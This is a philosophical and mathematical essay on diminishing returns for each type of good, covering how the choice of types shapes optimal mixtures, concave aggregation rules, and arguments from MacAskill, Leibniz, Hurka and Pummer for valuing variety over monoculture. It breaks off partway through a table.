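# Diminishing returns for each kind of outcome, and the problem of deciding what counts as a kind

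## Types, amounts and the rule that combines them

Many questions in ethics depend on how good a whole outcome is, given the good things in it. Judging this requires an aggregation rule, a function that takes the amount of each good and returns one number for the overall value. The simplest rule is addition. Total utilitarianism, for instance, adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives and ranks outcomes with higher totals as better.

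If we simply add up the value of everything in an outcome, the best plan for someone with a fixed budget and a free choice of what to make is to find whatever gives the most value per unit of resource and make only that. *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that the philosopher William MacAskill wrote for the research group Forethought, calls the result a monoculture, a world that consists almost wholly of copies of one sort of life. MacAskill finds such a world impoverished even if every copy has an excellent life, and he doubts that he is alone in this. A common repair is to count each additional unit of a kind of good for less, so that after enough of one kind, the next unit of another is worth more. But somebody has to decide what the kinds are, and the best plan depends on that decision.

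### Types and tokens

If a band plays "Hey Jude" on Monday and Tuesday, it gives two performances of one song. If it plays "Yesterday" on Tuesday instead, it gives one performance each of two songs. Each song is a type, and each performance of it is a token. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced these terms in 1906, with the example of a printed page on which "the" occurs about twenty times and can be counted as twenty words or as one. *Types and Tokens*, an encyclopedia entry by Liebesman, makes the same point with a note that tells a child to remember her homework and uses the word "homework" three times. It is correct to say that the note contains four words, counting tokens, or two, counting types.

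In ordinary talk, we recognize many types, and Liebesman speaks of a "plenitude" of them. Monday's performance is a token of "Hey Jude", but also of Beatles songs, rock, music and things that happen on a Monday. All of these descriptions are correct, so anyone who wants a rule that treats types separately has to first choose a level of description and sort all possible outcomes into types that do not overlap. Such a sorting is called a partition. "Hey Jude" and "Yesterday" belong to different types in a partition into songs, but to the same type in a coarser partition into just music and mathematics, where a proof would be an outcome of a different type.

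In *Millian Superiorities*, a paper on whether some goods outrank any quantity of others, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz set a strict standard for when two objects count as the same type. The objects must be equally good, and swapping one for the other must leave the value of every larger whole unchanged. Music as a whole is not a single type by this standard, since a fine performance and a dull one differ in value. Forethought leaves the level of well-being out of the type, so a faint joy and an intense joy can belong to the same type even though one contributes more of it than the other.

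This second usage suits a rule with diminishing returns because it allows a separate idea of amount, meaning how much good of one type exists before diminishing returns are applied. One superb concert may add more to the amount of music in a world than ten dull ones, so counting performances does not measure that amount. Amounts of music and mathematics must also share a unit, or it would make no sense to say that a given budget buys more of one than of the other. This is a large assumption, but simply adding the amounts together requires it too.

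### From a plain sum to a mixture

Suppose there are ten units of resource, and each produces 3 units of good if spent on music or 2 if spent on mathematics. Under a plain sum, moving a unit from mathematics to music always adds 1 to the total, so the total is highest, at 30, when everything goes to music. A best plan that spends everything on one type is called a corner solution.

The size of the gap makes no difference. If mathematics yielded 2.999 per unit, it would still get nothing, and only an exact tie would leave the division open. MacAskill imagines a case that shows how harsh this is. Some moment of love or insight is far more wonderful than anything people have experienced so far, but another moment that uses the same resources is very slightly better. The world then consists of near-endless repetitions of the better moment, and the other never happens.

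We now pass each amount through a concave function before adding. A concave function is one whose increments shrink as its input grows. With the square root, for example, amounts of 4, 9 and 16 count as 2, 3 and 4. Spending all ten units on music then scores about 5.5, and spending them all on mathematics scores about 4.5. Spending six on music and four on mathematics scores about 7.1, and no other division does better. A best plan like this one, which spends something on every type, is called an interior mixture.

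The square root has no upper limit, so with enough music its contribution can exceed any given value. Other concave functions level off, which is called saturation. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give a deliberately artificial case in which the first object of a type is worth 2, the second adds 1, the third adds a half, and so on. Each new object still makes the whole better, but the total never reaches 4, so a single object of another type worth 5 is better than any number of these. Their example works only because they drop the assumption that several objects of one type are together worth the sum of what each is worth alone. Diminishing returns for each type also require dropping this assumption, whether or not the function has an upper limit.

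The point of adopting such rules is that diminishing returns for each type replace the corner solution with a mixture. But they also have an unwelcome effect, because the best mixture depends on how outcomes are partitioned into types. Suppose somebody divides music into songs and instrumental pieces. Each still yields 3 units of good per unit of resource, mathematics still yields 2, and the rule still adds square roots, now of three amounts. The best plan becomes 3.75 units of resource for songs, 3.75 for instrumental pieces and 2.5 for mathematics. Music as a whole rises from 6 units to 7.5 and mathematics falls from 4 to 2.5, although nobody has discovered anything about the worth of either and producing them takes the same resources as before.

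How much this matters depends on who, or what, is applying the rule. An optimizer is any agent or process that searches for the outcome that scores highest on a given rule, and optimizers differ in how many outcomes they can reach. A committee with only three plans on the table may never notice the problem:

| Plan | Score with two types | Score with music divided in two |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on music | 5.5 | 7.7 |
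| Everything on mathematics | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Half on each | 7.0 | 8.6 |

(In the last column, songs and instrumental pieces each get half of whatever goes to music.) The even split is best on either list, so the committee can safely leave the list vague. But the list matters for an optimizer that can divide the budget in any proportion, which puts six units into music under one list and seven and a half under the other.

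A still stronger optimizer can also invent new things to produce. It may then find near-duplicates, which the list counts as separate types even though their differences seem not to matter. Each one starts at the steep end of its own curve. A careless boundary in the list can then affect the outcome more than the difference between music and mathematics does. This doesn't require malice or a misreading of the rule, since a search for the highest score will find such outcomes if they exist.

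Human societies have mostly been in the committee's position. Forethought observes that they have not so far faced a clean choice between a varied world and a uniform one, and that institutions that enforced uniformity tended to make people worse off. Digital minds, if they prove possible, could change that. A civilisation could search for the designs that produce the most well-being per unit of resource, then copy and rerun those minds exactly, in enormous numbers. MacAskill's answer is to replace sharp types with degrees of similarity, which removes the hard boundaries but still requires a way to measure similarity.

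### Income and the worse off

Two better-known ideas use the same bending curve, and it is easy to mistake diminishing returns for each type for one of them.

Diminishing returns to income is the more familiar idea. A hundred pounds does more for a poor person than for a rich one, because the poor person has more urgent things to spend it on. This is a fact about what resources achieve, and a plain sum of well-being already accounts for it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz mention a household example, in which someone who owns one knife would benefit much less from a second knife than from a fork. The value here is instrumental, because people want cutlery for what it lets them do.

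Instrumental effects can also produce mixtures. If the good musicians are all busy and each further unit of resource produces less music than the last, even a plain sum will at some point favour mathematics. That mixture disappears once each copy of the best item takes the same amount of resources to make, as exact digital copying would allow. The example of music and mathematics therefore holds the yields constant at 3 and 2, so that any variety in the best plan comes from the aggregation rule.

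The other idea is prioritarianism, the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Derek Parfit gave the best-known statement of it in a 1991 lecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines a prioritarian as someone who applies a concave function to each person's lifetime well-being and adds the results. If one person is at 10 and another at 2, a transfer that brings them to 7 and 5 raises the prioritarian score but doesn't change the plain sum. The formula has the same form as the one for music and mathematics, but it adds across persons instead of types.

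That substitution can change how worlds rank. Suppose twenty-five people each have a well-being of 4. In one world, all of them get it from music. In a second, sixteen get it from music and nine from mathematics. With square roots, the prioritarian score is 25 times 2, or 50, in both worlds. The rule for types adds up the good of each kind across everyone before taking the square root. The first world has 100 units of music, which count as 10, while the second has 64 of music and 36 of mathematics, which count as 8 plus 6, or 14. The rule for types therefore ranks the second world higher, but any prioritarian rule of the standard form ranks the two equally, because its only input is levels of well-being.

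Giving priority to the worse off therefore does not protect against monoculture, and may even favour it. Forethought compares a world of diverse and very good lives with a world of the same size in which everyone is a copy of the best-off person in the first. The second world has higher total and average wellbeing and is more equal, so a prioritarian has every reason to prefer it.

*Does Welfare have Diminishing Marginal Value?* (2019), a post on a philosophy blog, takes an intermediate position. It objects that prioritarianism can favour giving a person a smaller benefit at a bad time in life over a larger benefit at a better time, even though this is worse for that person. It suggests instead that happiness and other basic goods add less to a person's welfare the more of them that person already has, and that everyone's welfare counts equally. This is closer to diminishing returns for each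 type, because it concerns kinds of good and is not merely instrumental.

But the curve starts again with every new person. One reader of the post imagines a recluse who is content to dust his collection of pogs (cardboard game discs) and who asks a powerful machine to replace everyone on Earth with copies of himself, because he needs so little to be satisfied. The reader thinks the post's proposal might block this request, but it probably wouldn't, because each new copy starts with no happiness, at the steepest part of his own curve. If anything, the proposal makes the copies look like a better use of resources. The reader also suggests that diversity itself may contribute to value, which does bear on the request, but is uneasy about trading human welfare for it. There is some reason for this unease, since with the budget of ten units, the best mixture of music and mathematics contains 26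 units of good and the corner solution contains 30.

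## How diminishing returns produce a mixture

The amount of good lost by choosing a mixture depends on how far apart the yields are and how sharply the curve bends. Both effects are easier to see with a wider gap than 3 to 2, so in the next example music yields 4 units of good per unit of resource, mathematics yields 1, and the budget is 100.

The general problem needs only a few symbols. A planner has a budget B and a fixed list of n types. Spending xᵢ on type i, at a yield of aᵢ per unit of resource, produces the amount yᵢ = aᵢxᵢ. Each type has a weight wᵢ, which sets how much it counts relative to the others, and one concave function f applies to every amount. The value of the outcome is

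V = w₁f(y₁) + w₂f(y₂) + … + wₙf(yₙ)

and the planner looks for the spending that makes V as large as possible. No xᵢ can be negative, and together they cannot exceed B. In the examples each weight is 1, except where another figure appears.

### Equal value at the margin

The marginal value of a type is the extra value from spending one more small unit of resource on it. It equals wᵢaᵢf′(yᵢ), which is the type's weight times its yield times the slope of f at the amount already there.

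Suppose the planner uses square roots and starts with an even split, which produces 200 units of music and 50 of mathematics. The slope of the square root at y is 1/(2√y), so another unit of resource adds about 0.141 if it goes to music and about 0.071 if it goes to mathematics. Moving a unit from mathematics to music therefore raises the total. Each such move lowers the marginal value of music and raises that of mathematics. Both are about 0.112 when music gets 80 units of resource and mathematics gets 20, and no further move helps.

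This works for any number of types. If two types both receive resources but differ in marginal value, shifting a little from the lower to the higher raises V, so the plan was not the best one. In a best plan, all types that receive resources have the same marginal value, and the first unit given to any other type would add no more than that.

When f is concave, any plan that uses the whole budget and meets this condition is a best plan. If f is convex, a plan with equal marginal values can be the worst one. For example, if we replace the square roots with squares, marginal values are equal when music gets about 6 units of resource and mathematics about 94. That plan scores roughly 9,400, compared with 10,000 for giving everything to mathematics and 160,000 for giving everything to music.

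Mathematicians call the general version of the condition the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. According to TU Berlin's *KKT Conditions and Water-Filling*, William Karush derived them in a largely unnoticed 1939 master's thesis at the University of Chicago. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker found them independently in 1951, and Karush didn't get credit for being first until the 1970s.

### How the bend sets the shares

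The logarithm gives the simplest answer. Its slope at y is 1/y, so the marginal value of spending on type i is wᵢaᵢ/(aᵢxᵢ), and the yield cancels to leave wᵢ/xᵢ. Setting this equal across types makes spending proportional to weight, whatever the yields are. Music and mathematics get 50 each, and if music had three times the weight of mathematics, they would get 75 and 25. A higher yield makes each unit of resource produce more of a type, but having more of that type makes each further unit of it less valuable, and with the logarithm these two effects cancel exactly.

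Other curves strike a different balance. A convenient family is f(y) = yᵖ/p, where the exponent p is below 1 and not 0. (Dividing by p keeps the function increasing when p is negative, and the logarithm fills the gap at p = 0.) The slope is yᵖ⁻¹, and equal marginal values then require that

xᵢ is proportional to (wᵢaᵢᵖ)^(1/(1−p)).

The square root is the case p = 1/2, up to a constant factor that doesn't affect the best plan. The outer exponent is then 2, and with equal weights spending is proportional to yield, or 4 to 1. For p = −1 the outer exponent is 1/2, and spending is proportional to 1/√aᵢ, or 1 to 2. As p falls without limit, the rule approaches one that depends only on the amount of the scarcest type, and the best plan under that minimum rule makes the two amounts equal.

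| Rule | Spending (music / mathematics) | Amounts | Total good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (p = 1) | 100 / 0 | 400 / 0 | 400 |
| Square root (p = 1/2) | 80 / 20 | 320 / 20 | 340 |
| Logarithm (p = 0) | 50 / 50 | 200 / 50 | 250 |
| p = −1 | about 33 / 67 | about 133 / 67 | 200 |
| Minimum | 20 / 80 | 80 / 80 | 160 |

The more productive type gets the larger share of the budget when p is positive. When p is negative, the less productive type does, because the rule then penalizes imbalance so heavily that the planner has to make up for the low yield with extra spending. Suppose a discovery raises the yield of music from 4 to 16. With square roots, music's share of the budget rises from 80 percent to about 94 percent. With the logarithm it stays at 50 percent, and with p = −1 it falls from 33 percent to 20 percent. The amount of music goes up in all three cases.

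The last column shows how much total good is lost by favouring balance. The plain sum would produce 400 units of good. The logarithm produces 150 fewer, and the minimum rule produces 240 fewer. The algebra doesn't determine how much good a planner should give up for balance, so the choice of p is itself a judgement about value.

Splitting the budget sacrifices much less total good when the yields are nearly equal. With yields of 3 and 2.999, the square root divides the budget almost exactly in half with hardly any loss of total good, so even a gentle curve deals with the case in which the corner solution looked worst.

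Engineers who divide network capacity among users use the same family of functions. *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) gives each user's contribution as x^(1−α)/(1−α), where x is the user's transmission rate, so α is 1 − p. Setting α = 2 means minimising the sum of 1/x over all users. Engineers call this minimum potential delay fairness, a name that fits because the time to send a packet is proportional to 1/x. As α grows without limit, the rule gives priority to the user with the lowest rate.

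The parameter can also be read as setting an exchange rate. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) explains that one more unit for the party with less is worth (larger amount ÷ smaller amount)^α units from the party with more. In the mixtures above, the amount of music is 16 times that of mathematics with the square root, 4 times with the logarithm and twice with p = −1. Raising these ratios to the powers 1/2, 1 and 2 respectively gives 4 each time, which is also the number of units of music that the resources for one unit of mathematics could have made. The condition of equal marginal values therefore means that the planner stops when the rate at which the rule trades one good for the other matches the rate at which resources can be switched between them.

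The logarithm has a second description, which engineers call proportional fairness. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) defines an allocation as proportionally fair if no feasible change makes the sum of everyone's percentage gains and losses positive. The 80/20 split fails this test because moving ten units of resource to mathematics lowers music by 12.5 per cent but raises mathematics by 50 per cent. From an even split, the same move lowers music by 20 per cent and raises mathematics by 20 per cent, so the changes sum to zero. An allocation that passes also maximises the product of the amounts, which is 10,000 for the even split and 6,400 for either 80/20 or 20/80.

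Setting α = 1 means maximising a product, which is John Nash's solution for two parties bargaining over a deal. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* notes that the bargaining arguments might seem to justify α = 1 over other values. It is hard to see how they would here, because they begin with parties who can walk away, and music and mathematics have no interests to bargain for. Any case for one curve over another has to come from what people find valuable about having more than one kind of good.

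### When a small budget still goes to one type

Every curve in the table except the plain sum and the minimum rule becomes infinitely steep as the amount approaches zero. The first small amount of a missing type therefore adds more per unit of resource than any other use, so the best plan includes every type at any budget. The shares don't depend on the budget, so doubling B doubles each xᵢ.

Concavity alone does not guarantee this. For example, f(y) = ln(1 + y), where ln is the natural logarithm, is strictly concave but has a finite slope of 1 at zero. The marginal value of resources for mathematics therefore starts at 1, while the marginal value for music starts at 4 and falls as 4/(1 + 4x₁), reaching 1 when x₁ is 0.75. A planner with a budget of 0.75 or less spends all of it on music, just as under the plain sum.

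As the budget grows beyond that point, the planner splits it more evenly. With a budget of 1, music gets 0.875 and mathematics 0.125. With 10, they get 5.375 and 4.625. With 100, they get about 50.4 and 49.6, which is almost the same split as the ordinary logarithm gives.

Whether a budget is small depends on the scale of the curve. In f(y) = ln(1 + y/s), s is the amount of a type at which the slope has fallen to half its starting value, and mathematics gets nothing until the budget passes 0.75s. If s is 1,000, a budget of 100 goes entirely to music. Forethought's proposal includes by default what it calls soft saturation, meaning that value grows almost in proportion to well-being until there are very many similar experiences. The proposal has no list of types, but a listed type with such a gentle curve would behave like one with a large s. A society with few resources would then choose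 much as a total utilitarian would, and their choices would diverge only at a very large scale.

The solution for ln(1 + y) has a useful picture, which engineers call water-filling. Imagine a tank with a stepped floor, where the section for each type has a height of 1/aᵢ. Music, with its high yield, has a floor at 0.25, and mathematics has one at 1. The planner pours the budget in as water. At first it collects only above the music floor. Once it is 0.75 deep it reaches the mathematics floor, and from then on it rises over both. If L is the final water level, each type gets the depth of water above its floor:

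xᵢ = L − 1/aᵢ, or nothing if this is negative.

With a budget of 100, L is 50.625. Unequal weights change the formula to wᵢL − 1/aᵢ, which corresponds to a tank with sections of different widths.

Engineers use this method to divide transmitter power among communication channels. In *Water Filling in Communications*, Gowers, Hill and colleagues work through an example with three channels, whose floors are at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and a total power of 1. The best division is 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, which brings the water level to 1.333 in all three. With half as much power, the level would reach only 1.15, so the first two channels would get 0.35 and 0.15 and the third would get nothing. Channels of poor enough quality get no power, as TU Berlin notes. The planner can identify them only by comparing them with the other channels.

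Other concave curves work similarly. The planner picks a common marginal value and funds each type until its marginal value falls to that level, skipping any type that starts below it. If this leaves resources unspent, the planner lowers the common value and tries again. Types therefore enter the plan one at a time, in order of weight times yield.

Some kinds never enter the mixture. The function f(y) = y + ln(1 + y) is also concave, but its slope falls only from 2 at zero towards 1. Music's marginal value never drops below 4, and that of mathematics starts at 2, so the best plan is all music at every budget. Mathematics eventually gets a share only if the slope falls far enough to make up for the difference in yields.

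### Sums, means and empty types

Many writers prefer an average to a sum. The power mean with exponent p is

M = ((y₁ᵖ + … + yₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p),

and at p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all n amounts. For a fixed list of types with equal weights, M rises exactly when the sum of yᵢᵖ/p rises, so both have the same best plan and every row of the table applies to both.

The power mean is easier to interpret than the sum of square roots because it is in the same units as the amounts. The 80/20 plan has a sum of about 22.4 and a power mean of 125, so it is exactly as good as a plan with 125 units of each type.

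The geometric mean and the sum of logarithms can still rank gambles differently. With the yields of 4 and 1, the best geometric mean that a planner can reach equals the budget. If the choice is between a guaranteed budget of 100 and a coin toss for either 20 or 200, a planner who maximises the expected geometric mean takes the toss, because its expected value is 110. A planner who maximises the expected sum of logarithms refuses, because the toss is only as good as a guaranteed budget of about 63. The two measures also differ when the list of kinds gets longer, since only the geometric mean involves dividing by n.

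A harder problem arises when a listed type is empty. If all 100 units go to music, the geometric mean is √(400 × 0), which is 0, and the sum of logarithms is minus infinity. Negative exponents have the same effect, because yᵖ grows without limit as y approaches zero. But with the square root, an empty type adds nothing to the sum, and the all-music plan has a power mean of 100, compared with 125 for the best mixture.

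At p = 0 and below, then, one missing type is enough to reduce the mean to zero. A world in which 999 of 1,000 listed types flourish and one is missing has a geometric mean of zero, the same as a world with nothing in it. This seems absurd as a comparison of how good the two worlds are. The planner also gets no guidance if the list includes a good that nobody can produce, because every available plan then scores zero. The logarithm is worse still under uncertainty, because if every plan carries even a tiny chance of leaving one type empty, every plan has an expected score of minus infinity. The expected geometric mean is less sensitive to such risks, since a 1 per cent risk of losing mathematics altogether lowers it by only 1 per cent.

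One fix is to add a constant inside the logarithm. A related rule in the bargaining literature multiplies together each party's gain, u − d, over a baseline d. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* gives this version too. A baseline of −1 for every type turns ln(y) into ln(1 + y). An empty type then scores zero instead of minus infinity, but small budgets go to a single type again. A positive baseline makes the veto stronger, since any type at or below d then counts as empty.

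Power functions with exponents between 0 and 1 avoid both problems, because they have an infinite slope and a finite value at zero. But they can still leave very little for the weaker type. At p = 0.9, music gets 4⁹, or 262,144, times as much as mathematics, which gets about 0.0004 of a unit out of 100. This is an interior mixture by definition, but it would hardly satisfy someone who objected to a monoculture.

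### Curves with and without a ceiling

The logarithm, like the square root, has no upper limit. Forethought's toy example instead uses a curve that saturates, f(y) = y/(1 + y), which equals 1/2 at y = 1 and 3/4 at y = 3 but never reaches 1.

The ceiling has little effect on how a large budget is divided. Since y/(1 + y) equals 1 − 1/(1 + y), it is the p = −1 curve with 1 added to the amount and a constant added to the result. At a budget of 100, the best plan is therefore close to the p = −1 row of the table, with 33.5 for music and 66.5 for mathematics. At small budgets, the shift in the amount matters. Music gets everything until the budget passes 0.25, the shares are equal at a budget of 1, and above that mathematics gets more.

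The ceiling matters much more for whether a large quantity of one good can make up for the absence of another. Suppose a world with only music has to match the best mixture that a budget of 100 can buy. With square roots, it needs a budget of 125. With ln(1 + y), it needs about 2,560. With the saturating curve, no budget is enough, because music alone always scores below 1 and the mixture scores about 1.98. Even a budget of 1, split equally, scores exactly 1 and so beats music alone at any budget.

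Anyone who thinks that enough of the best thing could in principle outweigh variety will find this too strong. But someone who thinks a monoculture is impoverished however large it gets may find the unbounded curves too weak, because they let a finite amount of other goods make up for each missing kind. With square roots, that amount is only a quarter of the budget.

A ceiling also changes how the rule treats gambles. With square roots, which have no ceiling, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a budget over 100 million, and otherwise nothing, is better than a certain budget of 100. However small the probability, some budget is large enough to make the gamble better. Forethought calls the corresponding feature of a theory fanaticism and points out that a bounded theory avoids it, since an unlikely event can add at most its probability times the whole range of possible value. In the two-type example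 the ceiling is 2, so a certain outcome worth 1 is better than any gamble that has less than an even chance of success and leaves nothing if it fails.

The usual argument for accepting such gambles offers the planner a series of trades, each for ten times as much at 99.9 per cent of the previous chance. Every trade looks obviously good, but enough of them leave the planner with a minute probability of something enormous. With the saturating curve, a planner who starts from a budget of 1 accepts the first four trades but refuses the fifth, from 10,000 to 100,000. By then the score is within about 0.0002 of the ceiling, so a tenfold increase in resources would add less than the extra 0.1 per cent risk takes away. Forethought regards this as a principled place to stop, because further resources could only add things very similar to what already exists in abundance.

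A ceiling on the value of each type limits total value only if the ceilings add up to a finite number. With an endless list of equally weighted types, total value would again grow without limit. Curves with negative exponents, such as −1/y, are also bounded above, since they never exceed zero, but they fall to minus infinity when a type is empty. Forethought's curve removes that penalty by shifting the amount. The shift also makes the slope at zero finite, so very small budgets go to one type.

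### Repetition within each type

All of these results assume that each type has a single yield. But a planner who decides to spend 80 units on music still has to choose which music to make. Suppose there are three possible performances, which yield 4, 3.99 and 3.5 units of good per unit of resource, and the planner can copy each as often as the budget allows. The amount of music is then 4 times the spending on the first, plus 3.99 times the spending on the second, plus 3.5 times the spending on the third.

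This amount is a plain sum, and the planner applies the curve only to the total. However much the best plan spends on music, it spends all of it on the first performance, because that produces the largest sum. The figure of 4 was in effect the yield of this best performance. The second performance, though almost as good, never takes place. Mathematics likewise consists of copies of whichever proof yields the most good per unit of resource.

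This holds for every increasing f. Making f bend more steeply moves resources from music to mathematics, and giving it a ceiling limits what either can contribute, but neither change gives a reason to prefer a new performance to another copy of the best one. Apart from exact ties, the best world contains at most as many different things as there are types on the list.

With a short list, the mixture is still close to a monoculture. Forethought objects to the standard theories because they never rank any population above one made up of exact copies of a small number of beings. A world of one performance and one proof, each repeated as often as its share of the budget allows, has the same defect. Under this rule, the second performance will take place only if someone lists it as a separate type. With square roots, its share of the budget would then jump from zero to about 44 units out of 100.

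## Why more of the same kind might be worth less

Algebra shows what follows from a concave curve, but not why anyone should adopt one. A planner who puts resources into mathematics as well as music ends up with less good in total, and needs a reason to think the loss is worth it. The most direct reason comes from Forethought's comparison of two worlds, Variety and Homogeneity. Variety contains diverse and very good lives. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but they are all copies of the best-off person in Variety.

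People in Variety differ enormously in body, personality, interests and accomplishments. Hardly anyone has a near-duplicate, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone has the same character and life history. MacAskill judges Variety to be better and draws the general principle that, other things equal, a world with a wide range of excellent lives is better than one where everyone lives the same excellent life.

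### How two mild principles favour Homogeneity

Almost all prominent theories of the value of populations conflict with his view because they satisfy two principles. Under the Pareto principle, one world is better than another if both contain the same people, some are better off in the first, and nobody is worse off. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of well-being.

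Suppose Variety contains only a painter at 8, a botanist at 9 and a singer at 10. If we raise the painter and the botanist to 10 without changing what kind of life either leads, we get Variety*, which is better than Variety by Pareto. Homogeneity contains three copies of the singer, all at 10. Variety* also contains three people at 10, so the two are equally good by Anonymity. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety. The same argument works for any number of people.

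Anyone who prefers Variety has to reject one of the steps. The second is the obvious one to reject, because it removes the painter and the botanist. If each of the three lives is its own type and the planner adds square roots, Variety scores about 9.0, Variety* about 9.5 and Homogeneity about 5.5. The first step raises the score, as it should, but the second lowers it, so the rule violates Anonymity.

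In other cases it violates Pareto as well. Suppose the painter and the botanist take up the singer's way of life, and both rise to 10. Two people are better off and nobody is worse off, but the score falls from 9.0 to 5.5. Forethought keeps both principles only for comparisons in which the types stay fixed. MacAskill points out that this has precedents. Someone who thinks the natural environment is valuable in itself must also deny that a world is always better when everyone gains slightly but the environment is ruined.

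People may prefer Variety simply because variety is useful. It supports learning and exploration, and people who live among others unlike themselves tend to lead better lives. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter version thinks the example can't rule this out. If everyone in Homogeneity is a copy of one person from Variety, the friends that person remembers don't exist, and all those relationships are fake. On many theories of well-being, the copies are then much worse off than the original. If they instead know that they are copies, they live in a duller world and meet nobody different from themselves.

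MacAskill accepts that variety is often useful, but says that Homogeneity still seems worse to him after he allows for this. The example stipulates equal or higher well-being for everyone, so a strict reader has to disregard the fake friendships. It is harder to know whether anyone's intuitions reflect that stipulation. People who have found variety useful all their lives may still prefer it when told that it isn't useful here.

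### Variety within a life and the first of a kind

A second argument starts from what people would choose for themselves. Suppose you could live for an extraordinarily long time. You could either relive the best possible experience over and over, or have a wide range of experiences that are almost as good. Forethought expects most people to choose the variety, even if the repeated experience were guaranteed never to become boring.

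The step from one life to many relies on an older idea, which C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare both used. To judge an outcome impartially, you imagine living through every life in it and ask how good that would be for you. On this view, if you would want variety across one very long life, you should also want it across all the lives in a world. MacAskill claims only that if variety matters within a life, it matters at least somewhat across lives.

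But exact copies have no memories of one another. A closer comparison is someone who forgets each experience before the next begins and can't tell that any of them is a repeat. Offered the best experience or a slightly worse one, such a person might well choose the best every time. Some people will still feel that the life as a whole has missed something, but they probably preferred Variety already, so the argument may not persuade many people.

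The third argument concerns goods that seem to have special value because they exist at all. Michelangelo's *David* was worth more than any of its replicas, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. MacAskill suggests that experiences and lives might have this kind of value too. He adds that people who think only well-being matters could accept this idea and say that the *David* was special because it made a new type of experience possible.

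In these examples, the first instance differs from later ones in more than novelty. A replica of the *David* has a different sculptor, and the first polar expedition faced dangers and uncertainties that later ones did not. The examples also suggest that value drops steeply after the first instance and changes little afterwards. MacAskill's preferred curve is almost straight until very many similar experiences exist, so the second instance adds nearly as much value as the first. Someone who thinks firsts are especially valuable would need a curve that bends much earlier, or a separate bonus for the first instance.

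### Leibniz, Brentano and Hurka

The idea that repetition makes a world poorer is ancient. Plato and Plotinus held versions of the principle of plenitude, on which a perfect creator would make many forms of worthwhile life instead of only the best one. Leibniz especially needed such a principle because he held that a perfectly wise and good God must have chosen the best of all possible worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil*, one charge he had to answer was that God should have done better. If rational and virtuous beings are the noblest creatures, one could fairly ask why the best world contains anything else.

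In section 124 of *Theodicy*, Leibniz writes that wisdom requires variety, and that to multiply one thing alone, however noble, would be both excess and poverty. His examples include a library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil and a diet of nothing but partridge. They are easy to agree with, perhaps because the extra items do less for somebody. A reader has no use for a second Virgil, and a diner gets tired of partridge. That reason doesn't apply to happy lives, because an extra one is good for the person who lives it, however many others resemble it.

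The philosopher Franz Brentano and his students stated the idea without reference to use. Chisholm (1986) develops several of their suggestions in a study of Brentano's theory of value. Under the principle of variety, a whole that combines two unlike goods is better, other things equal, than one that combines two similar goods. Every curve from the previous section that starts at zero and bends throughout implies this principle. The principle is much weaker than any such curve because it compares only goods of equal value, so it gives no guidance on how much total good a planner should give up for variety.

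Hurka (1987), in *The Well-Rounded Life*, comes closer to giving an exchange rate. He uses economists' indifference curves, which join combinations of equal value, to compare amounts of intrinsic goods such as knowledge and achievement within a life. On his view, the worth of a little more knowledge compared with a little more achievement depends on how much knowledge the person already has relative to achievement. The power curves have this property exactly, since their exchange rate depends only on the ratio of the two amounts.

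Hurka argues that balance is good in itself but that pursuing it has practical drawbacks as well as benefits, so for most of us the best life involves moderate specialization. This is his reply to the objection that balance makes people dilettantes, who do many things and none of them well. Suppose that skill grows with the square of the time someone spends practising, and that the value of each pursuit is the square root of the skill reached. The square and the square root cancel, so every division of time between two pursuits has the same total value. If skill grows any faster than that, specializing completely is best, even though a given total of skill is still worth more when it is balanced between the two.

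Even with diminishing returns for each kind of outcome, a world of identical people can get the top score if each life is balanced. If music and mathematics are the only two kinds, a world of identical people who each divide their time between them in the best proportion scores as high as any world can. One of Forethought's readers imagines copying a "master of all trades", whose life includes friendship, sport, scholarship and art, and asks what would be missing. He suspects that people dislike the idea of copies because they picture lives with little in them. He adds that if finely specialized lives also count as new kinds, the rule may reward collecting permutations more than anything people care about.

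### Lives that are rich in only one sort of good

Hurka's balanced lives are easy cases for diminishing returns. In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) argues that lives very high in some goods and very low in others pose a serious difficulty for the idea. He is challenging pluralism about well-being, the view that at least two types of thing are good for people in themselves. Its main rival is hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself.

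Pluralism has an initial advantage over hedonism. Suppose two lives feel exactly alike, but one has real friends and real knowledge and the other is spent in a simulation. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, which most people find hard to accept.

Pummer thinks it plausible that if a life has no pleasure and enough pain, there is a finite limit on how well it can go, however much knowledge, friendship and rationality it contains. This limit follows from hedonism, but pluralists have to build it into their theory, and Pummer argues that each way of doing so has an implausible consequence.

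One way is to set a threshold of pain. The limit applies above the threshold, while below it enough knowledge and friendship can raise a life's score without limit. Two pleasureless lives can then differ only slightly in pain but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If both gain the same amount of knowledge, then as that amount grows, only the score of the life with less pain rises without limit. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity, and he argues that adding a second threshold for pleasure doesn't remove it. Making the threshold vague may not help either. If there is a sharp line that nobody can locate, or if it is true that there is a line but indeterminate where it is, two almost identical lives can still have scores that are arbitrarily far apart.

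The geometric mean behaves in much the same way. A life with 10 billion units of knowledge scores zero if it has no pleasure and 10,000 if it has one-hundredth of a unit of pleasure. The gap grows without limit as knowledge increases.

The pluralist can instead apply saturation within a life, and put a ceiling on what the other goods contribute. Pummer illustrates it with four painless lives, each with 100 units of pleasure, and a ceiling of 1,000:

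| Life | Units of other goods | Contribution to well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 5 | 300 |
| P | 200 | 999 |
| W | 500 | 999.99 |
| V | 20,000,000 | 999.999 |

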